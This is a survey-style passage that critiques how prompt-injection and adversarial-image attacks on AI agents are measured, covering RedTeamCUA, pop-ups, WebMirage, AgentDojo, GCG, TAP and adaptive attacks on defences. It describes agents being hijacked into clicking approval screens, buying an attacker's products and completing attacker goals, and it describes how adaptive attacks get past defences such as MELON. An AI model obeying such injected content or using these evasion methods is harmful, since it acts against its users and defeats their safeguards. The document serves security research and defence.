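Operator has two protections that depend on a person. It asks for confirmation before important actions, and a separate safety check pauses it when it seems to have encountered an injection. The test had no person in it, so Liao and colleagues in effect assumed that the user would refuse every time. They counted an attack as blocked if the safety check went off at any point, or if Operator asked for confirmation while pursuing the attacker's goal.

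RedTeamCUA also tested the opposite assumption, in which the user approves everything. The ASR in the main test rose from 7.6% to 30.9%, and the end-to-end rate rose from 10% to 42%. Operator's safety in ordinary use therefore depends heavily on its users. As an illustration, if each attack produced one approval request and users approved half of them, the end-to-end rate would be about 26%. Because approving everything overrides both protections, this test doesn't show how much each one contributes.

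The users in RedTeamCUA's tasks seem unlikely to notice an attack. One is new to Ubuntu and wants a tool to monitor the processor, and another has just installed Docker, a program for running software in isolated containers. When the agent asks to change a system file during set-up, they would probably not know whether the change is necessary. An expert would refuse more often, but may also be less likely to need the agent's help.

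Liao and colleagues tried another way of keeping the user in charge, telling the agent to find the instructions and report them without running anything. The ASR fell to zero for Sonnet 3.7 and to 1.4% for Operator with all confirmations approved. But the scripts check only what the agent does to the computer, so if the agent passed the attacker's command on to the user, who then ran it, the test would still record a failed attack.

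An approval screen doesn't guarantee that a person has approved anything. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), researchers asked browser agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to summarise a page containing a planted note. The agents left the page, opened an approval screen on another site and granted access to a third party's software. Operator's confirmations go to the user through the agent's own software, but a website's consent page doesn't protect the user if the agent can click the button itself.

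### Results from newer agents

Researchers who reused the benchmark in the second half of 2026 got very different ASRs for different agents. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which presents a new computer-use model, reports ASRs of 0.7%, 15.6%, 16.4% and 36.6% for four models. The model with the lowest ASR completed the most user tasks (80.7%), and the model with the highest ASR completed the fewest (70.5%). Evidently, an agent that is better at using a computer isn't necessarily easier to exploit.

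*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found much higher rates on ownCloud, one of the three services. On an adapted version of the benchmark, attacks through a shared PDF in ownCloud succeeded in 76% of tasks against an unprotected agent using Qwen3.8-27B and 67% against one using GPT-5.6-Luna. On the forum and RocketChat, the rates were between 13% and 38%. On an adapted version of WASP, attacks on the same agents succeeded in only 9% and 14% of GitLab tasks and never on the forum. Incompetence can't easily explain those low rates, since the same agents completed so many attacks on ownCloud. The results fit better with the suggestion in *ceLLMate* that WASP's attacks are weak, although the attacks in the two benchmarks also require different actions.

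These rates can't be added to the series from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, because they come from different selections of cases. *SIR* (2026), a study of automated attacks, drew 50 of RedTeamCUA's forum cases at random, which avoids the original selection problem. Its rates should therefore represent the forum cases better, but they can't represent the other two services.

Saban has the agent work through the whole task, and instead accounts for lost agents by also reporting the ASR for only those runs in which the agent was capable of the user's task. This separate figure is useful because incompetence can raise an ASR as well as lower it. GPT-4o couldn't complete any of Saban's multi-step tasks, yet one attack in six counted as a success. That attack was meant to make the agent stop working, and the task would have failed anyway.

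Saban's handwritten attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded in none of 140 multi-step cases. In one set of 40, the agents were capable of the user's task in 28, so incompetence can't explain all the failed attacks in that set. Saban concludes that RedTeamCUA is among the techniques that no longer work, but the audit's table marks it as untested. The 50% rate for Opus 4.6 is another reason to doubt that conclusion, since RedTeamCUA's attacks also use a fixed handwritten template.

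One possible explanation is that Saban's attacks stayed inside the browser, while RedTeamCUA's ended with actions on the user's computer. Saban found a similar difference between browsing and coding. When the same two models worked as coding agents, the most effective malicious instruction file succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Training may have made models more resistant to malicious web pages without making them equally careful about what they run on a computer. Running RedTeamCUA's cases on Sonnet 4.6 would test this directly.

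## Testing on a fixed page layout: pop-ups and adversarial images

An attack that reaches the agent can still fail because the page looks different from the one the attacker prepared for. Suppose the headphone seller alters a product photo so that agents looking at the shop will choose that product. The change is too faint for a person to notice, but it affects how a model reads the screenshot. Researchers call this an adversarial image. It works every time on the copy of the shop's results page that the seller used to prepare it, but the next shopper will see a different page.

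In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the Chinese shopping site JD.com for "Apple" in two sessions. The same product photo appeared in a different place each time, surrounded by different products and banners.

Many agents also choose from a numbered list of page elements, and the numbers change with the page. If the seller's photo makes the model answer "click 3", the agent picks the seller's headphones only when they are number 3. With four products in random order, an attack that produced this answer every time would succeed on 25% of pages, but a tester who always kept the headphones at number 3 would measure 100%.

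### Attackers who can draw on the screen

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), a well-known early study, gave the attacker control over part of the screen. It showed fake pop-ups to agents built on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported an average attack success rate of 86%.

That figure means the agent clicked the pop-up at 86% of the steps where one was on the screen. The test software ignored the click and showed a pop-up again at the next step if there was room, so a single run could add many clicks to the total. The pop-ups still harmed the agents' work, cutting the number of tasks they completed by about half.

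The attacker in this study knew the user's request, the pop-up's position and how the agent's software worked. Zhang, Yu and Yang compare this attacker to someone who buys an advertising slot, exploits a flaw in a website or emails a clickable image. But an advertiser wouldn't normally know what a stranger has just asked an agent to do. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for a desktop agent that saw only screenshots, and from 92% to 34% for one that also received a list of labelled elements. It fell from 62% to 8% for a similar agent on VisualWebArena, a set of test websites.

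Zhang, Yu and Yang conclude that knowing the pop-up's position matters much less, which is true of the agents with labelled elements but not of the agent that saw only screenshots. On the desktop, when the attacker didn't know the position, the click rate fell from 92% to 73% for the agents with labelled elements and from 93% to 11% for the screenshot-only agent, which had trouble working out where to click. Most of the measured danger to that agent therefore depended on the attacker knowing exactly where the pop-up would appear.

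Counting steps can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is. In one test, an agent with extra warnings clicked the pop-up at only 10% of the steps where one appeared, but it clicked at least once in 44% of tasks. A single click could be enough to cause harm if the pop-up installed malware.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) criticises earlier tests for using fixed pop-up templates that the agent often couldn't dismiss. Its own pop-ups match what the agent is doing and have two buttons. Either button closes the pop-up, but the attack counts as successful only if the agent clicks a particular one. Newer models are also much harder to fool, as Huang and colleagues found with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

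### Images prepared for one screen

Ordinary sellers and forum users can upload pictures but can't create pop-ups. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) measured how much the effect of an adversarial image depends on the rest of the screen. They altered part of a desktop wallpaper, or the picture in a social media post, so that an agent built on the open-weight model Llama 3.2 would run a harmful program.

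An adversarial image prepared for a single screenshot worked every time on that screenshot and never on new ones. When the screen stayed the same but the user's request was new, it worked 31% to 100% of the time. An image prepared on 12 screenshots worked on new screens 75% to 100% of the time.

The first of these results is a clean demonstration because only the screen changed. The second is less reassuring for an attacker than it looks, because the new screens weren't very different from the old ones. The desktop icons moved but never covered the image. The other posts in the social media feed changed, but the malicious post always came first. The image also filled about a seventh of the screen, far more than a typical product thumbnail.

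*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker less space. It introduced VWA-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks on VisualWebArena's classified ads, forum and shop. In the image attacks, the attacker can make faint changes to one picture of their own, which covers less than 5% of the page. Each test starts the agent where the picture appears and checks at the end whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The ASR reached 67% against GPT-4V and 31% against the newer GPT-4o.

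Both of those rates depended on an extra open-weight model in the agent, a captioner that describes pictures in words for the main model. The attackers prepared each picture against this captioner alone, without any surrounding page, and 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text. Because the captioner converts the picture into text before the main model reads the page, the picture's position on the page matters much less than it would without the captioner.

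The attack was weaker without the open-weight captioner. It succeeded 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its own captions, and 10% when GPT-4o read the picture as part of the full screenshot. To find out why, Wu and colleagues tested the attack on simulated pages. It succeeded 55% of the time with a relatively large picture and no text describing the original image, but 13% with a small picture and such text beside it. So the success rate depended heavily on the picture's surroundings even before anyone rearranged the page.

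### Rearranging the page

To test attacks on changing pages, Zhang, Li and colleagues built simulations of six websites, including Amazon and the music service QQ Music. They filled these with content from the real sites and varied the position of the altered picture and what appeared around it. None of the other pictures or user requests in the test had been used to create the attack.

Earlier methods had a low average ASR on four open-weight models, at 4% to 6% for a method similar to Wu and colleagues' and 6% to 11% for a version of Aichberger and colleagues'. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had overestimated how well these attacks expose agents' weaknesses.

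They then designed an attack for changing pages, called Chameleon. Its average attack success rate (ASR) was between 17% and 50%, depending on the model. Much of the improvement came from preparing the adversarial image on many varied simulated pages. When they used only 100 real screenshots instead, the ASR fell from 33% to 17% for one model and from 50% to 34% for another. Agents on changing pages were therefore more vulnerable than the older attacks had suggested.

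Chameleon's attack success rates probably understate the danger. The attack was meant to make the agent open a particular web address, and it counted as a success only if the model's answer matched the expected command exactly. An extra space or a "www" counted as a failure. However, the rates could also overstate the danger, because most of the tests covered a single answer to a screenshot, without a browser to carry it out. The researchers did run one complete demonstration, in which the agent opened the attacker's page.

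The comparison with Aichberger and colleagues' attack may also be unfair. That attack needed about 20,000 rounds of optimisation or more to prepare an image that worked across many screens, while Zhang, Li and colleagues report using 5,000 for their own experiments. If they ran the older attack for no more than 5,000 rounds, it may not have reached its full strength.

### Scoring the click that the browser makes

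*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, published in October 2026 by a team at the University of Utah, retested VWA-Adv and Chameleon with a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. The team used four agent set-ups and 2,250 tasks, such as buying a product or booking a place to stay. Most of the tasks were on 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and the rest were in VisualWebArena's shop. On the public sites, the team swapped the altered picture into the page inside its own browser, so no real shopper saw it.

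By this measure, Chameleon was the strongest of the older attacks, with an average ASR of 17.4%. The team's own attack, WebMirage, averaged 91.9%. It is designed to work despite changes in the picture's position, its neighbours and the numbering of page elements. It also accounts for how the agent's software turns the model's answer into a click.

Both averages come from layouts that the attacker used to prepare the picture. The team tested new layouts separately, using an agent called SeeAct with five models. The averages in this table, calculated from the published rates, give equal weight to each model and to each of four kinds of website.

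| Attack | Familiar layouts | New layouts | Range on new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | 13.9% | 1.2% | 0–5.5% |
| Chameleon | 16.0% | 6.6% | 0–12.5% |
| WebMirage | 88.4% | 84.4% | 60.9–95.1% |

Testing on familiar layouts multiplied VWA-Adv's average attack success rate by about 12 and Chameleon's by more than two, but raised WebMirage's by only about 5%. Fixed-layout results have no standard correction, because the size of the error depends on whether the attacker prepared for layout changes.

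The fixed layout made VWA-Adv look more effective than it was. On new layouts it succeeded 1.2% of the time, but another attack succeeded against the same agents 84% of the time. VWA-Adv's low success rate reflected a weakness in that attack, so a tester who took it as evidence that the agents were safe would have made a much bigger error than the one the fixed layout caused.

Hijacked agents in WASP often failed to get far enough through the attacker's task to do much harm, but in WebMirage they usually finished it. SeeAct clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and completed the purchase, booking or selection in 86.9%. An agent that can do the user's task can usually do the attacker's as well, because buying the wrong headphones, for example, takes the same skills as buying the right ones. When an attack failed after the click, the usual cause was a login page, a pop-up or a page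 that didn't load.

The Utah team also tried a defence that gave each page element a random code instead of a predictable label. WebMirage's ASR on retail tasks fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents' success on the users' own tasks also fell, from 100% to 15.9%, because the models had trouble using the codes. The low ASR is partly another case of security by incompetence, and it may rise with models that can handle the codes.

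### What the 91.9% measures

WebMirage's attacker has white-box access to the agent while preparing the picture, because the team wanted to find the worst case. At test time the attacker controls only the picture and doesn't know the user's exact request. The exact wording mattered little, since the average ASR fell only from 94.1% to 89.8% when the team reworded requests in 30 different ways. The pop-up attacker, by contrast, depended heavily on knowing what the user wanted.

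All six models were open-weight, and most dated from 2023 or 2024. They included LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-Vision and Qwen2-VL, which are much less capable than the models behind leading agents in late 2026. Newer models might resist the attack better, but training a model to ignore instructions on a web page may do little against a picture that changes which product seems like the best match.

The team included only tasks in which the agent succeeded without an attack and chose something other than the attacker's item. Excluding tasks where the agent already chose that item is a good control, because those sales would have happened without the attack. Requiring the agent to succeed without an attack probably raises the ASR, since an agent that often failed partway through a task would give the attacker fewer chances. The 91.9% therefore applies to tasks the agents can already do.

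Even the new layouts changed only the altered picture's neighbours and its place among similar positions, such as those in a product grid. The preparation didn't cover arbitrary changes to the whole page. A more controlled test used 420 retail tasks with four competing products on each page. The ASR was 91% with three new neighbours, 86% with three changes of position, and 80% with both kinds of change. A redesigned website or a phone-sized screen could lower it further.

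The size of the picture mattered more. WebMirage succeeded 97% of the time when the picture filled 10% of the screenshot, 85% at 5% and 63% at 2%. This may help explain why it did worst on home services, where listings often had small thumbnails. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs, as many websites do with uploads, reduced the overall ASR from 91.9% to 75.2%. The team measured these effects separately, so the results don't show how well the attack would work with a small, compressed picture in an unfamiliar position.

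The 17.4% for Chameleon deserves at least as much suspicion, because a competing team had to adapt the attack to a new task. Both studies tested Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5. The results for Qwen2-VL are fairly similar. Chameleon's original average was 17%, and the Utah team got 12% to 20% on familiar layouts, depending on the kind of website, and 5% to 13% on new ones. For LLaVA-1.5, the original average was 50%, but the Utah team got only 10% to 20% on familiar layouts and 2% to 10% on new ones.

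Differences between the tests could explain some of this. The Utah team changed the goal from opening a web address to clicking an item, and halved the permitted change to the picture. In the team's own tests, halving that limit cut WebMirage's ASR on retail tasks from 94% to 73%, so it probably lowered Chameleon's ASR too.

The team attributes Chameleon's poor results on familiar layouts to its attempt to control the model's whole answer, including text that the agent's software later discards. But WebMirage still averaged 70.4% when the researchers made it do the same, so that handicap can't account for most of the gap between 17.4% and 91.9%. WebMirage's handling of changing pages may explain more of it, or the adapted version of Chameleon may have been weaker than the original. Neither possibility affects WebMirage's success rate, but both make the comparison an unreliable measure of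 how much better WebMirage is.

### Changing the model as well

A seller can't choose which model a shopper's agent uses, so the Utah team prepared pictures on one model and tested them on others. The ASR was still 81.2% to 93.5% within a model family, whose members largely share the components that process images, but only 4.5% to 23.8% across families.

Some of the successes across families may have been luck, because a model that was merely confused by the altered picture would sometimes pick the attacker's item by chance. But the team found that the picture made the attacker's intended command more likely for every model it tested, even when the agent chose something else. This suggests the attack had a real but weak effect across families.

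Other adversarial images have transferred less well, even between closely related models. Chameleon succeeded 14% and 19% of the time in two examples of transfer between related models, and never when the transfer was to or from LLaVA-1.5, which belonged to a different family. An image that Aichberger and colleagues prepared on three versions of Llama 3.2 failed on a fourth. The attackers' goals may explain the difference. WebMirage only has to make the model choose one item from a short list, while Aichberger and colleagues' image has to make it write an entire harmful program without a mistake.

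Attackers who target a closed model can't prepare a picture on the model itself, so they prepare it on other models and rely on the attack transferring. Wu and colleagues did this with openly available image models when they attacked GPT-4o without the open-weight captioner, which produced the 10% and 19% rates given above. The Utah team didn't test any closed models. It also left out agents that click on screen coordinates instead of choosing from a list, so WebMirage's results may not apply to them.

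Transfer could matter more to the seller than success against the original model. Suppose that 10% of the agents visiting a shop use models from the family the seller prepared for, and that the attack works on 88% of them, the average for transfer within families. If it never works on the others, it will succeed against about 9% of all visiting agents. If it works on 15% of the others, roughly the average across families, the total rises to about 22%, and most of the affected agents will be using models the seller did not prepare for.

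## Giving the attacker full access to the model: white-box tests on AgentDojo

WebMirage's attacker could study the agent's weights, and the images it made mostly failed against models from other families. Text attacks raise the same problem. Few people have the weights of a leading closed model, so a white-box test may measure a threat that hardly anyone poses. It may also measure that threat badly, because how useful the weights are depends on the attacker's method for exploiting them. A June 2026 study used AgentDojo's simulated tools to compare attackers with and without the weights on the same tasks.

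### AgentDojo's simulated workplaces

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated workplaces: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack-like chat service, a travel agency and a bank. The agent works by calling tools, small programs that read and change a store of made-up data. Sending an email, for example, only adds a message to a simulated mailbox. Unlike the model in InjecAgent, the agent chooses all its own tool calls, and some tasks take as many as 18.

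Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, called an injection task. The original release had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which gave 629 pairs within the four workplaces. The collection has since grown to more than 900 pairs. The injection sits in content that a stranger could plausibly have written, such as an email or a web page. But the researchers know which tool calls each task requires and put the injection where the agent will look, so exposure is close to 1.

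After each run, a program inspects the simulated data to see whether, for example, the money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The ASR therefore counts only runs in which the agent completes the attacker's whole goal. One such goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the ASR for that goal was 0%.

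AgentDojo also measures utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. An agent that refused to do anything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Utility also helps to identify agents that seem secure because they aren't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. Among the models of 2024, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack.

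Researchers still use AgentDojo widely. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers, and *Heads of Security* (2026) used it to test a defence on two open-weight models. *Heads of Security* capped the length of each run and counted any run that exceeded the cap as a failure for both the user and the attacker, so a cap imposed by limited memory can lower the attack success rate (ASR).

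### Two automated attackers

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr picked five user tasks and four attacker goals from each workplace, for 80 pairs in all. They then adapted two methods developed for jailbreaking chatbots.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needs the model's weights. It changes the injected text piece by piece, using the gradient to estimate which changes will make the model more likely to agree to the attacker's request. TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) needs only the agent's responses. One language model writes injections, another scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the highest-scoring attempts.

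Each method had a single-task version and a universal version. The single-task version was for an attacker who knows the user's exact task, while the universal version used 18 training pairs from three of the workplaces to search for reusable wording. The team ran every search four times and tested each resulting injection six times.

| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | below 1% |
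| GCG, universal | 24.1% | below 1% |
| TAP, single-task, GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal, GPT-5 as attacker | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| TAP, single-task, GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| TAP, universal, GPT-5-mini as attacker | 10.7% | 0.4% |

Qwen3-4B is a small open-weight model, and GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading closed model when the team ran the experiments. The team couldn't run GCG directly on GPT-5, so the GCG figures for that model come from injections prepared on open-weight models. The team also ran GCG on Gemma3-4B, another small open-weight model, which resisted the attack better than Qwen3-4B but completed fewer of the users' tasks. For technical reasons, the team couldn't run TAP on Gemma3-4B.

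When GPT-5 wrote the injections, the attacker without access to the weights succeeded almost twice as often on Qwen3-4B as the attacker with access. But when GPT-5-mini wrote the universal injections, TAP, the black-box attack, succeeded less than half as often as GCG, the white-box attack. A black-box attack success rate therefore partly measures the skill of the attacking model, and it will go out of date as attackers get better models.

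TAP's attacker also gets more access than the label "black-box" suggests. In the single-task version, it sees the user's request and the conversation so far, and after each attempt it receives the agent's full reply and any tool calls. The study's settings allow roughly 100 attempts in a single search, none of which count towards the ASR. An attacker could do much of this by renting the same agent and practising on it, but not when emailing a stranger's custom-built assistant.

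### How many tries the attacker gets

Hofer and colleagues also report Success@4, the share of task pairs on which an attack worked in at least one of the four searches. For the universal TAP attack on GPT-5, Success@4 was 30%, while the average ASR was 4.7%.

Four single tries per pair, with an average success rate of 4.7%, could succeed on at most 19% of pairs. The 30% must therefore include repeated tests of the same injection, with up to 24 tests per pair. If every pair had been equally vulnerable, 24 independent tests would have succeeded at least once on about two-thirds of them. So GPT-5 was fairly safe on most pairs and repeatedly vulnerable on a minority. The single-task attack had nearly the same ASR, 4.5%, but worked at least once on only about 14% of pairs.

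An attacker with one attempt at one victim should expect about a 4.7% chance of success, but the 30% figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying on the same kind of task.

TAP's rates are probably too low even for this set of tasks. The judge that guides the search is given only the agent's first response, and on Qwen3-4B, about half of the attacks it predicted would succeed failed AgentDojo's final check. Because a search stops once the judge's score is high enough, some searches ended with an injection that didn't work. The attacking model's safety training also lowers the rates, and a criminal could avoid this by picking a model that doesn't refuse. With GPT-5-mini, 47% of searches ended in a refusal or an empty injection, and 23% still did after the team found ways to reduce the problem.

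GPT-5 often resisted attacks by asking the user a clarifying question instead of acting. Nobody in AgentDojo answers, so the attack fails. A real user might notice something wrong, but might also tell the agent to go ahead.

### Why the weights helped so little

An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, including running TAP on a private copy of the model. The best white-box attack on Qwen3-4B must therefore succeed at least as often as TAP, which succeeds 45.2% of the time on these tasks. GCG's 24.1% success rate measures only one way of using the weights, so reporting it as the result of full access underestimates the threat by nearly half.

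To test what the gradient contributed, Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided changes with random ones and kept the rest of the method the same. On the office and chat tasks, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the guided version about 25%. The gradient is the main reason GCG needs the model's weights, but it gave no visible advantage here. The weights may still be useful, because the random version also relied on the model's internals to score its changes.

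GCG also had a limited budget and might have done better with more computing time. A search for a single task took about an hour and a half on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 36 minutes for TAP, and a universal search took almost 22 hours. The team attributes GCG's weakness to unstable optimisation "under reasonable compute budgets", which is a narrower claim than saying that gradient attacks don't work on agents.

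Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also call current gradient attacks "still unreliable". Hofer and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that gradient methods were the weakest on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues ran their gradient attack only against a defence designed to stop jailbreaks, not on AgentDojo. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attack based on reinforcement learning. The evidence that gradient attacks do badly against agents therefore comes mostly from small models and one version of one method.

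Better methods may already exist. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new white-box attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on a model trained to resist injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated methods. However, the attacks only had to make the model output a fixed word.

### Carrying an attack from one model to another

An attacker who wants to hijack a closed model can prepare an injection on an open one and hope it transfers. Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG injections prepared on Qwen3-4B transferred unchanged to seven other models.

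| Model attacked | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the team prepared them) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The rates for Qwen3-4B are much higher than in the main test because the team used only 20 task pairs on which the attack had already worked. This is a sensible way to test whether a working attack transfers, but it overstates how often an attack on a new task would succeed. If the ratio between the two models' success rates were the same on all 80 pairs, the rates for Qwen3-32B would be about 9% and 18%.

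The model's family mattered more than its size. The injections still worked about a quarter of the time on Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but they almost never worked on GPT-5-mini.

This test covered only GCG, whose injections contain a lot of gibberish tuned to one model. Attacks in ordinary language might transfer better, though Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition as evidence that these don't transfer either. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published 95 attacks from the competition that had succeeded on Qwen but failed on every closed model. But the organisers may have chosen those 95 because they didn't transfer, in which case the sample can't be used to estimate how often such attacks transfer.

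An older experiment gives a clearer comparison. In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) attacked the web agent SeeAct running on GPT-4V and on Gemini 1.5. GCG injections prepared on an open model never worked on either. The team then trained a language model to write injections, using feedback from the agent under attack. Its injections worked 97.5% of the time on GPT-4V and 99.8% on Gemini. Only 18% of the injections that succeeded on GPT-4V also worked on Gemini, even though they were in readable English.

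Those success rates themselves overstate the risk. The attacker could edit hidden parts of the web page, which requires the site owner's access, and Xu and colleagues scored only a single step. But the attacker had the same powers in all three tests, so comparing them is still informative. The attack succeeded when the attacker could practise on the target model, which didn't require the weights.

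### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Designs leak, and people who rely on a secret design may discover the leak too late. Security researchers have generalised his principle into a rule that tests should assume the attacker knows the system.

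Nasr and colleagues follow the rule and add that the attacker should have plenty of computing power, so that the test measures the defence rather than the attacker's resources. Their results show that knowing how a defence works can help the attacker. MELON, which is designed to detect hijacked agents by running them a second time with a different request, let through 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

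In WASP, by contrast, Evtimov and colleagues object to tests that give the attacker full knowledge of the agent. Most web agents are closed, and their developers restrict which sites the agents can visit, so a real attacker has to work without inside access.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify what the attacker knows. Kerckhoffs's principle is about a system's design, which for an agent includes its instructions, tools and defences. Attackers can often work these out by using the product, so it is reasonable to assume they know them. It's less clear that the principle covers the weights. A cryptographic key can stay secret because it is small and easy to replace. Weights are neither, but a company can still guard them, and most attackers will never see them. Hofer and colleagues therefore assume in every test that the attacker knows the agent's design, and treat access to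 the weights as a separate question.

Knowing about the victim is different from having access to the model, and its value varies a lot. In the original AgentDojo tests, a generic injection succeeded against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time. Addressing both the user and the model by their correct names raised this only to 47.7%. Getting the user's name wrong cut it to 23.2%, so an attacker who isn't sure of the name does better to leave it out.

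Knowing the user's task mattered less when the attacker was more skilled. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections for Qwen3-4B, the ASR was 36.6% with a known task and 10.7% with the universal version. When GPT-5 wrote them, the two rates were almost the same. The universal injections also worked nearly as well on Qwen3-4B for travel tasks, which were not used in the search, but they failed completely on travel tasks when GPT-5 was the target. A strong attacker can apparently make up for not knowing the task, at least against a weak model.

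### Using a white-box result

The white-box attacker is realistic for a company that runs its agent on an open-weight model. Anyone who knows or can guess which model the company uses can download the same weights and practise for as long as they like. If the company has fine-tuned the model, the attack has to transfer to another model in the same family, and the Qwen results suggest that it could keep much of its success rate.

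For the same model and tasks, a white-box ASR is a lower bound on what the strongest attacker could achieve. A high rate proves that the weakness exists, but a low rate may mean only that the tester used a poor method. A low rate should therefore count as evidence of safety only after several different methods have failed, including ones that don't use gradients. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, choosing the best of four handwritten injections for each task raised the ASR by about 10 percentage points over using the best single injection for every task.

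A white-box ASR on one model is very weak evidence about a closed model from another family. Applying Qwen3-4B's GCG rate of 24.1% to GPT-5 would overestimate those injections' success by a factor of at least 24. Their failure on GPT-5 does not show that the model is safe either, because TAP worked at least once on 30% of task pairs. Testers outside the company need to attack the closed model itself. The competition's contestants did this without any weights and succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model.

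The developer of a closed model can also run a white-box test on it, as OpenAI does with its own models. The result is a lower bound on the damage that someone with stolen weights could do. It could overstate the threat from attackers without the weights, depending on which attack the developer chose. A GCG test of Qwen3-4B, for example, would have produced a lower result than GPT-5 achieved without access to the weights.

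## Replaying fixed attacks: adaptive attackers against published defences

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay existing attacks. AgentDojo comes with several, and the developer of a new defence can run them against an agent with and without the defence and publish the difference. These attacks are static, meaning they stay the same whatever the agent does. An adaptive attacker watches how the agent responds and revises the injection until it works or the attempts run out.

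### How an attack set goes stale

In the original AgentDojo tests, a generic injection succeeded against GPT-4o almost half the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran one of the benchmark's standard injections against GPT-5 Mini in 2025, it never succeeded, even though the agent had no added defence. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect that developers have trained newer models on that injection. This is a guess, because they can't see the training data, but it fits Nasr and colleagues' finding that an adaptive attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. The 0% result therefore showed only that GPT-5 Mini could resist one well-known injection.

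Defences can become specialised in the same way. Many filters are classifiers trained on known injections. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoDojo* that a defence can do well on a benchmark by recognising superficial features of the benchmark's attacks.

Attackers also change what they write. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed injections that a browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Attempts to manipulate the agent's role rose from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. The team also counted 614 combinations of attack type, page position and goal, 133 of which first appeared in 2026, and saw this as a sign that attacks keep diversifying. This is weaker evidence of change, because the total number of combinations observed can't fall as more injections are collected.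 The 2026 sample was about as large as the 2025 one, so some of the 133 may be rare combinations that the earlier sample missed.

Dingeto and Leeney (2026) keep the attack scenarios in *AgentRedBench* private to try to prevent them from becoming stale. Developers submit a defence or an agent, and the maintainers run the test and return scores without the transcripts. This should stop models from memorising the scenarios, but it makes the scores hard for outsiders to check.

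### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 under the adaptive attacks.

Some of these defences add text to the model's input, and some train the model to resist attacks. Others filter out suspicious content or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The team used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by language models, and human contestants. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. They tested eight of the 12 on AgentDojo, and the other four on jailbreaks or on text tasks in which the model has no tools.

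The AgentDojo tests used the search and the contestants. The search works much like TAP, with a limit of 800 tries per case.

Static attacks can greatly understate the ASR, as results for two simple defences show. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. In their summary, Nasr and colleagues report an ASR for these defences as low as 1% under static attacks and above 95% under the search, but their full results vary more. The table gives the static rate, followed by the rate under the search.

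| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

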